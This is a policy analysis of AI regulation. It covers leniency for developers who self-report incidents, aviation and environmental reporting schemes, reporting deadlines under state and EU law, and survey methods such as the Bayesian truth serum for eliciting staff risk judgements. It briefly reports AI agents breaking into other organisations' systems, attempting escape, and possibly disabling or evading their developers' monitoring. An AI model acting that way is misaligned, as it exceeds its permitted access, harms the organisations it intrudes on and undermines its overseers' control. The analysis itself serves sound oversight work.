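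A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for the reasoning behind the number. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is built around four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers. One is that models have not attempted this during internal use, which complete records could refute. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is a prediction, but evaluators can test it with staged examples.

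Suppose a developer explains its 1% risk estimate as a 20% chance that an agent attempts something seriously harmful, multiplied by a 5% chance that monitoring fails to stop it. An auditor can stage 200 harmful attempts and count how many get through. If 50 do, monitoring fails 25% of the time and the risk is 5% by the developer's own reasoning, so the regulator should refuse the model.

If only ten get through, the audit supports the 5% figure, at least for attempts like the staged ones. It can't support the 20% figure, which is a judgement about how a new model will behave in situations nobody has seen. One honest expert might put that chance at 10% and another at 40%, which would make the overall risk 0.5% or 2%. A developer that privately believed 40% could report 10% without contradicting any record in its files.

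## Legal leniency, confidentiality and the choice not to know

An auditor can examine only the records that a developer keeps. To learn about failures missing from those records, a regulator can treat developers that report them more leniently than developers it catches. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to do this without weakening deterrence.

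Leniency can lead a developer to report break-ins, escapes and near misses, which help a regulator judge whether the developer's private risk estimate is plausible. It cannot make the developer reveal the estimate itself, because holding a belief is not a violation.

### When confessing costs less than silence

Suppose one of a developer's AI agents has broken into another company's computers. The regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and the fine is $100 million, so staying silent costs the developer $10 million on average. If the regulator reduces the fine to $10 million for developers that confess, confessing costs the same as staying silent, and a slightly smaller fine makes it cheaper.

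The developer still expects a break-in to cost it about $10 million, so it has as much reason as before to prevent one. The regulator saves the effort of catching developers that confess, and Kaplow and Shavell point out that a developer that confesses also exchanges an uncertain penalty for a certain one. Robert Innes (1999) added that early confession lets repairs start sooner. Faster repair may be the largest benefit in AI, because the company that the agent attacked can fix the vulnerability before anyone else exploits it.

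Now suppose the developer also loses $20 million in reputation if the break-in becomes public. Staying silent costs it 10% of $120 million, or $12 million, on average. Since confessing would cost $20 million even if the regulator waived the whole fine, the developer stays silent. If the regulator keeps confessions confidential, and this cuts the reputational loss to $5 million, it can fine a developer that confesses up to $7 million without making silence cheaper.

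In general, let q be the chance of detection, F the full fine, R the reputational loss after detection and r the reputational loss after a confession. The highest fine that still draws a confession is

f = q(F + R) − r

| Situation | Average cost of silence | Reputational cost of confessing | Highest workable fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational loss | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| Public confession | $12 million | $20 million | None |
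| Confidential confession | $12 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Public confession, 25% chance of detection | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |

The last row shows that a regulator doesn't need secrecy if it catches enough of the developers that stay silent. A regulator could also reward reporting with something other than a lower fine. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. If rivals' reports were worth more than $8 million to the developer in the second row, it would confess publicly as long as the regulator waived the fine.

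A regulator can also be too generous. If it waives the fine when a developer confesses confidentially, a break-in costs the developer $5 million instead of $12 million. An $8 million precaution that would have prevented the break-in is then no longer worth buying.

### What a pilot gets for reporting

Aviation has the longest experience with this bargain. In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a talk by a director of Denmark's aviation regulator, traces the first American reporting system to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the system in April 1975.

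The FAA also punishes pilots, so it had NASA collect the reports. This made its promise of leniency easier to believe, because the FAA cannot misuse a report it never sees. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. If a pilot accidentally drops below the assigned altitude and reports it, NASA stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything else in the report that could identify those involved. The FAA says NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

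If the FAA learns about the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they produce the receipt. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have, and must have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or mistakes that show a lack of competence. The programme excludes accidents and crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports about them, and it forwards any it receives to the relevant agency with the reporter's name attached.

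An AI programme on these terms would cover an agent that tried to escape and failed, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face, which is closer to an accident. It would still collect reports of near misses. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered harms but left out near misses.

But the American programme mainly protects individuals, and a pilot gains little from flying at the wrong altitude. A developer may profit from the carelessness that led to an incident, so giving developers the same immunity would weaken deterrence more.

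### Denmark's experiment with immunity

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. According to Christensen, the regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that aviation staff who report an incident within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Staff who fail to report can be fined, and anyone who breaks the guarantee of confidentiality commits an offence. Employers can still retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety reasons.

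GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, reports that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Much of this 65-fold increase came from counting more kinds of event, including equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only about threefold. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

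In the Netherlands, air traffic controllers reported fewer incidents after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon, a journalist at *Flight International*, wrote that controllers then filed half as many reports.

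| What changed | Reports before | Reports after |
|---|---|---|
| Danish regulator had to reveal reports, 1997 | 1996 level | Half as many in 1998 |
| Danish immunity law, all air traffic control reports | 15 a year | 980 in the first year |
| Danish immunity law, aircraft too close together | 15 a year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Dutch controllers went on trial | Level before the trial | Half as many |

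The Danish law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, so the increase in reports does not show which change mattered most. Air traffic control also briefed its staff about the new rules and told people who filed reports what it had done with their information. The two falls in reporting are more informative because both followed a loss of protection. The Dutch case also suggests that the prospect of a trial can deter people from reporting even when the court imposes no penalty.

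### Why a rising count is hard to read

Dekker and Laursen use the number of safety reports to measure how willing people are to report. But the number also depends on how many things go wrong. If a developer reported five incidents last quarter and ten this quarter, its models may have failed twice as often, or its staff may have become more willing to report.

Officials can easily choose the more comfortable explanation for a rise in reported errors, as happened in American air traffic control. The errors that controllers reported rose by more than 50% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years, and the FAA attributed this mostly to better reporting. But *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), a government audit, found that part of the increase came from a real rise in errors, and that the FAA had no accurate baseline to measure against.

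In 2012 the FAA began automatically recording every time two aircraft came too close together. The count doubled to 4,394, according to Bellamy (2013), and the FAA again credited better reporting. The new recording system makes that explanation more plausible, and it also lets the regulator compare voluntary reports with automatic records. An AI regulator could likewise check what share of the escape attempts in a developer's automatic logs also appear in its incident reports.

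A steady flow of other reports can also help show whether a fall in reported incidents is real. According to Christensen, Danish private pilots strayed onto runways 23 times in 2002, when the regulator began a safety campaign, then 52, 31, 18 and nine times in the years to 2006. The campaign may have made pilots more willing to report at first. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year through early 2007, about the same as in 2002, so the later fall probably reflects fewer incidents more than a general loss of interest in reporting.

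A high number of reports does not prove honesty either. Staff who face a fine for not reporting may report every trivial fault and still leave out a mistake that would end their careers.

### What polluters confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers leniency to whole companies, which makes its programme a closer model for AI developers. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. A company that finds the violation in some other way can have that part reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law, which preserves some deterrence. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

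In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied who uses the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they would get immunity from prosecution. The formula predicts this, since a company that expects the regulator to catch it has more to gain by confessing.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and polluted less. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these companies, and these results justified the shift. But the companies volunteered, so some may have been about to improve anyway.

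Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico were more sceptical in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). They compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A lower fine may therefore be enough to persuade a company to report a missing form, but not a serious leak that would lead to lawsuits and publicity. AI developers might likewise report small monitoring faults but keep quiet about an agent that disabled the monitoring.

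### Keeping bad news off the page

A company that fears a lawsuit has to consider its internal documents as well as its reports to regulators. American courts generally cannot make a company hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, or material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. Many companies put lawyers in charge of investigating cyberattacks to get this protection, loosely called privilege.

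Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators of cyberattacks not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the company's staff and restricted who could see the findings. Some lawyers wanted no written report. Interviews can't show how many later attacks these practices caused, but a company's engineers will struggle to fix weaknesses they haven't been told about.

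The lawyers had reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about a data breach. The court decided that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it had not expected to be sued.

Lawyers may discourage written risk estimates for the same reason. An internal memo that put the risk at 5% would help prove in court that a published estimate of 1% was misleading.

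### Choosing not to test

A developer can avoid damaging documents more completely by not running the test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that a duty to disclose gives consumers more of the information companies already have, but can lead companies to collect less information.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. Publishing a clean result would earn the developer $5 million in extra sales, and publishing a bad one would cost it $20 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can hide a bad result and appear not to have tested its model.

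| Rule | Average gain from a clean result | Average loss from a bad result | Cost of the test | Net value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | $4 million | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Compulsory disclosure | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million | −$2 million |

The developer runs the test only when it can hide a bad result. If buyers grow suspicious of silence, hiding a bad result will help the developer less, but the developer may still test more when disclosure is voluntary.

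The effect of a duty to disclose depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same result, because the company pays whether or not buyers know about the danger. Under negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, a duty to disclose can still discourage testing. Strict liability would work less well for an AI developer that could not pay for the harm.

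A regulator can respond by making the test compulsory. This works for dangers the regulator already knows to test for, but the most valuable tests may be ones that only the developer's staff would think of. For those, the regulator needs to make the developer better off for running them, perhaps by granting leniency only for problems the developer finds through its own tests. The EPA similarly gives its largest penalty reductions for violations that a company finds through an audit.

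### What the law asks of AI developers

Developers of the most advanced models now have reporting duties in several places. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
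|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden, unless made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Attorney general can sue | Fines for misleading answers to official requests |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

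Both state laws also require regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these summaries do not include the underlying test data and that neither law provides for independent verification. New York requires developers to register, but California has no register of the companies its law covers.

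These rules offer much less protection than the American aviation programme. California exempts incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests, which limits the damage to a developer's reputation. But the state can pass incident reports to other agencies, and SB 53 contains no general ban on using them in enforcement. European officials must also protect confidential information, but the office that receives incident reports can investigate the developer that sent them.

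Leniency would have little value in California. If the chance of detection is 10%, waiving a $1 million fine saves a developer only $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with an approval worth $100 million. A European regulator could offer more, because the maximum fine there is 3% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, so a full waiver could be worth up to $60 million at the same chance of detection.

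California's good-faith exception is useful for early reports, because a developer that sends a hurried account of an incident and later finds part of it wrong has not broken the law if the account was reasonable at the time. But the exception also makes a falsely low risk estimate harder to punish. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer did not believe the estimate or had no reasonable basis for it, and the best evidence would often be a memo that was never written because the developer's lawyers advised against it.

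The event that starts a reporting deadline also matters. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. According to the governor's announcement, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer can therefore delay the deadline by taking longer to reach a conclusion. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also started the deadline once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The FAA's ten days can begin even earlier, when a pilot should have been aware of a violation, so avoiding knowledge of it doesn't give the pilot more time to report.

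It is too early to tell what these duties have revealed. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI followed an attack that was already public, so it is not evidence that confidential reports reveal hidden incidents.

Congress might also override the state laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, criticised a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had promoted. He said it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part of the draft, but Wiblin thought the changes it described were too narrow. A single federal duty could be easier to follow and enforce than several state ones. But if Congress removed the state duties without replacing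 them, developers in the United States would be free to keep most incidents to themselves.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows how these incentives combine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI's agent got into the statistics portal on 19 June while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed the agency that runs Medicare.

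The email therefore came at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of the breach, almost twice as long as California's SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident, though the breach probably did not count as one. The law mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. A regulator that wants to hear about such breaches needs a broader definition of a critical safety incident as well as a short deadline.

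OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. This may be true, since a company that reports an incident before understanding it risks misleading the people it is trying to warn. The European code addresses this risk by asking for a short initial report, followed by updates and a final report. A two-stage rule would have let OpenAI warn Australia in August and explain the incident in September.

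The government caused some of the later delay. The agency did not see the email for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Australia could have saved several of those days by giving developers a contact who was always on duty.

The Australian documents do not show that OpenAI had worked out whether it would be better off staying silent. If it had, it would have found a strong case for silence, because the agency had not announced any sign of a break-in for almost three months. Reporting the breach led to public criticism from the prime minister and to a taskforce that will consider whether anyone committed a crime. Another developer could reasonably decide not to search its own old records. But much of the criticism was about how late and how casually OpenAI reported the breach,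 so the developer could also conclude that it should search them and report quickly.

A regulator that wants quick reports can fine developers more for late reports than for prompt ones, but it should always leave a late reporter better off than a developer that never reports. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer will confess in confidence if the fine is no more than $7 million. If the fine for a late confession were $50 million, a developer that missed the deadline would do better to say nothing.

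### What leniency takes from victims

Confidentiality is hardest to defend when an incident has harmed someone. Suppose the break-in cost the other company $30 million, which it could recover in court if it knew who was responsible. Silence would then cost the developer $15 million on average (10% of $150 million), while a confession that reaches the victim would cost at least $30 million, so the developer will not confess.

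If the regulator keeps the confession from the victim, and the reputational loss is $5 million, the developer will pay a fine of up to $10 million to confess. The victim loses its chance of compensation, but that chance was worth only $3 million on average, because without the confession the victim had a 10% chance of learning the truth. The regulator could compensate the victim from the fine, but the victim would then know it had a claim for the other $20 million.

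A promise of secrecy harms the victim much more when the incident would have come out anyway. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Promising OpenAI secrecy at that point would have deprived Hugging Face of evidence about an attack that was already public. Leniency is easiest to justify for near misses and for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

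Competition law offers a compromise. Under a 2004 American law, a company that confesses to price-fixing under the government's leniency programme and helps the victims with their lawsuits can limit its liability to the harm it caused, instead of three times that amount. In the European Union, courts cannot order the release of the confession, but victims can seek emails and other records that existed before it.

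Applied to AI, the European rule would protect a developer's account of why its monitoring failed but leave the agent's logs available to the company the agent attacked. Similarly, the FAA cannot use a pilot's report but can use the radar record. A developer could undermine this compromise by keeping fewer logs, so a regulator that protects developers' accounts also needs to specify which records they must keep and for how long.

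## Surveying insiders when the truth cannot be checked

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's policy treats this ability as a warning that AI may soon make AI development too fast for anyone to assess the risks. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the model's system card.

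The survey asked what the model might do with better tools three months later, so an auditor could not have found the answer in Anthropic's records. A regulator that wants insiders' opinions on such questions has to ask for them, and needs a way to reward honest answers without knowing which are right.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

The 16 respondents judged whether three months of improvements to the model's supporting software and tools had a better than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

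Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model barely helped them in their own work. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The system card therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

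Anthropic had a reason to query those answers, but checking only the alarming ones biases the result. Suppose a fifth of all answers rest on a misunderstanding that a conversation would clear up. Talking only to the five people who said "yes" would reduce the "yes" count to four. Talking to all 16 people would also change about two of the 11 "no" answers to "yes", bringing the count to about six.

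METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". So 15 people, not 16, had put the chance below 50%, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

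METR's larger objection was that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the probability at 40%, they would all have chosen this most reassuring option. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that even a 10% chance should have stopped Anthropic from ruling the ability out. He also suspected that the follow-up had reminded staff which answer the company wanted. The survey's wording may have done so too, since it described the capabilities in the key question as ones "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

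METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field in the months since its release. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed. The survey's conclusion may therefore have been right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

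Anthropic's approach to these surveys has varied from model to model.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Answers | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users of its coding tool | None thought it met the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement | Set a limit in advance |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | Set no limit; questioned the five |
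| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 already possible, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Did not question anyone |

The limit for Opus 4.5 was lenient. Anthropic would rule the ability out if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model had it and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could have said "yes" without changing the decision. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have led to fewer alarming answers, and considered the results consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Mythos: The System Card* that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being a replacement, and that they did not.

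By the time it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was relying mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model and on measures of how fast its AI was improving. It published examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, which give readers more to examine than a count of opinions does. But people inside the company still decide what those mistakes imply.

METR recommends larger surveys, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or freedom to give any percentage. These changes would help staff who want to be honest, but would do little to get an honest answer from an employee who believes the probability is 30% and would rather not be the person who delayed a launch.

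### Comparing one person's answer with another's

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser showed how to reward honest opinions that nobody can verify. Their method, called peer prediction, treats each person's answer as evidence about what someone else will say.

Suppose a regulator asks engineers whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring. The regulator knows from experience that either 10% or 40% of engineers would honestly say "yes" about such a model, and considers the two equally likely. An engineer who believes "yes" should treat her own opinion as evidence that it is common. She is four times as likely to hold it if the share is 40% than if it is 10%, so she gives the 40% case an 80% chance and expects 34% of her colleagues to agree with her. By the same reasoning, an engineer who believes "no" expects 22% to say "yes".

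The regulator can do this calculation for them. If an engineer answers "yes", it records a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague has a 34% chance of saying "yes", and if she answers "no", it records 22%. It then grades the forecast against the colleague's actual answer with a Brier score. An engineer who believes "yes" expects 34%, so answering "yes" gives her the best expected score. Lying would worsen it by 0.12², or 0.0144 points.

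This works only if the regulator knows how common each opinion might be, and the engineers agree with its figures and expect their colleagues to be honest. If everyone says "no" regardless of what they believe, each of them gets a Brier penalty of 0.22², or about 0.05. Honest engineers can expect a penalty of 0.17 if they believe "no" and 0.22 if they believe "yes". Nobody gains by being the only one to say "yes", so everyone saying "no" is an equilibrium, and it gives everyone a lower expected penalty than honesty does.

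In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams had online participants play a peer prediction game repeatedly. Players coordinated on equilibria in which their answers conveyed no information. When the experimenters removed the peer prediction payments, most players consistently told the truth. A badly chosen reward can therefore be worse than none when people have little other reason to lie.

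### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec designed a method that does not require the regulator to know how common each opinion might be. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) has each respondent answer the question and also predict what percentage of people will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k then scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The respondent's own prediction for answer j is p_j, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

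The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 25% of engineers say "yes" and the mean prediction was 10%, each "yes" scores ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.92, and each "no" scores ln(0.75/0.90), or −0.18. The rest of the formula rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicted 25% and, with α at 1, −0.09 for someone who predicted 10%.

The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, even if only a minority gives them, so a respondent in the minority need not pretend to agree with the majority. An engineer who believes "yes" thinks that opinion is more common than her colleagues do, because she counts her own view as evidence. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. The table shows the expected scores, excluding the part for predictions, when everyone else is honest and the honest share is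 again equally likely to be 10% or 40%.

| What the engineer believes | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| No | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large enough group, and that no other equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected score for their answers. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be and update them correctly. It also assumes that people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else.

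That last assumption is a problem when one respondent knows something that nobody else does. Suppose a developer has discovered a dangerous flaw in its model, but most respondents are outside experts who have never seen the model. Respondents predict that 10% of people will call the model dangerous, and only 5% do. The developer would score ln 0.5, or −0.69, for admitting the danger and 0.05 for denying it. The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, so it can penalise a company for revealing what only it knows, which is often what a regulator most needs to hear.

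A regulator can also use the predictions without paying anyone. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017) that the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than respondents predicted, is often right when the majority is wrong. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes" and assume that others agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more popular than predicted. In the survey of engineers, "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer, although three-quarters said "no". A regulator shouldn't conclude from this alone that the model is dangerous, but it should ask the quarter who said "yes" what they have seen.

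Predictions may also reveal concerns that people won't admit to, because an employee can predict colleagues' answers without confessing to anything. If nobody at a company says "yes" but the average employee predicts that 30% of colleagues will, either staff misjudge one another or some are hiding their opinions.

### Trout's proposal to price risk by survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to set fees for developers. Because a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, Trout wants the government to insure developers against such losses and charge them a fee for each large training run. A public agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey would estimate how likely they are. Respondents would include independent experts and the developers.

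Trout argues that this would be cheaper than inspections and would draw on more private information. A developer could also reveal how risky it thinks a model is without disclosing the technical secrets behind that judgement.

However, developers that pay the fee have a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the agency averages the answers of 50 respondents, the disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, and the fee equals the expected harm. A developer that believes the risk is 5% but reports zero would lower the average by 0.1 percentage points and save $100 million.

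Trout offers three remedies for this conflict of interest and adds penalties for collusion.

| Remedy | Does it depend on money? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the payout for honest answers | Yes | The payout must exceed what the developer saves by lying |
| Leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee | No | Its rivals may know much less about its model |
| Make most respondents independent experts | Only to pay them for their time | Experts may not know what developers know |
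| Fine collusion and reward people who report it | Yes | Private agreements are hard to detect |

The payout could be enormous. In the earlier example, an engineer who believed "yes" expected to score about 0.3 points more by answering honestly than by lying. For honesty to outweigh a $100 million saving, each point would have to pay about $340 million.

The agency can remove this saving completely, at no cost, by leaving out the developer's own answer. A regulator that decides on releases could likewise ignore what a developer says about its own model and rely on everyone else's answers. But developers would then gain by exaggerating, because higher estimates raise their rivals' fees. A developer that claimed 50% instead of 5% would add about 0.9 percentage points to the average, or roughly $900 million to each rival's fee. Trout sees this rivalry as useful because it makes an agreement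 to understate risks harder to maintain. The agency could limit the exaggeration by using the median answer instead of the average.

The truth serum requires developers to expect honest answers from others, and a majority of independent experts would give them more reason to do so. It would not help a developer who knows something no one else does, as the example of the hidden flaw shows.

Trout also suggests barring developers from training a new frontier model unless they have taken part in the latest survey. This incentive requires no payment and could force developers to answer, though not to answer honestly.

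### Grading forecasts against another group's

*Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, offers a simpler way to get probabilities. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and grades each person on how close their forecast is to another group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to be well informed and to aim for the truth, their best guess at its median is close to their own honest estimate.

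Karger and co-authors tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters graded against their peers did about as well as those graded against the outcomes. The researchers then used the method for questions that could never be settled, asking skilled forecasters how various policies would affect the number of deaths from Covid-19.

A regulator could ask two panels of evaluators for the probability that a model causes a serious incident, and grade each panel against the other. Unlike scoring against outcomes, this would work without waiting for a catastrophe, even for models the regulator refuses to approve. But an evaluator who alone has found a flaw may believe the risk is 8% while expecting the other panel's median to be 3%, in which case she would score best by reporting 3%. The panels therefore need the same access to the model and a way to share evidence before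 they forecast.

The answer can also depend on the choice of comparison group. Karger and colleagues later used reciprocal scoring in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-term questions. A forecaster who wanted a good score would have to know which group's forecasts hers would be scored against.

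### What happened when researchers tried the truth serum

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum to ask psychologists about their own misconduct. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (2012), they emailed nearly 6,000 academics in the United States, and 2,155 responded anonymously. The researchers promised some of them a donation to a charity of their choice, which would be larger if their answers scored as more honest under the truth serum.

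| Practice | Admitted it in an ordinary survey | Admitted it with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had more effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend, which people have most reason to hide. However, the figures for falsified data rest on very few confessions. Because nobody knows the true rates, the higher numbers only suggest greater honesty. The result is encouraging for a regulator with no money to offer, because respondents received nothing themselves. But they risked little by confessing anonymously, and the promise to detect lies may have influenced them more than the formula did.

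In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch false answers. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when the researchers had not explained how the scoring worked.

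Morgan Frank and co-authors tested the method on larger groups of online workers in *Validating Bayesian Truth Serum in Large-Scale Online Human Experiments* (2017). They used games of chance, so they knew the overall pattern to expect from honest answers without knowing who had lied. Answers were closer to that pattern with the truth serum.

Philipp Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen found no such benefit in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022). It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which the truth serum had changed how people rated their agreement with statements about subjective topics. This time, any difference between the answers of people paid under the truth serum and those of people paid a flat fee was no larger than what statisticians consider a small effect. They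 also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changed respondents' own.

These results may not conflict. Weaver and Prelec gave people something to exaggerate, and John and her co-authors asked about behaviour people wanted to hide. Schoenegger and Verheyen's participants may have had little reason to lie, and the truth serum can't improve answers that are already honest. An AI developer's staff have something to hide, but they stand to lose far more than anyone in these experiments did.

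### When the respondents work together

Sixteen people are too few for Prelec's formula. Suppose everyone at a company predicts that 1% of colleagues will say "yes". If only one of 16 employees says "yes", the share is 6.25%, and she scores ln(6.25/1), or about 1.83, whether or not she believes her answer. The regulator could leave her own answer out of the count, but then the share would be zero and her score would be minus infinity.

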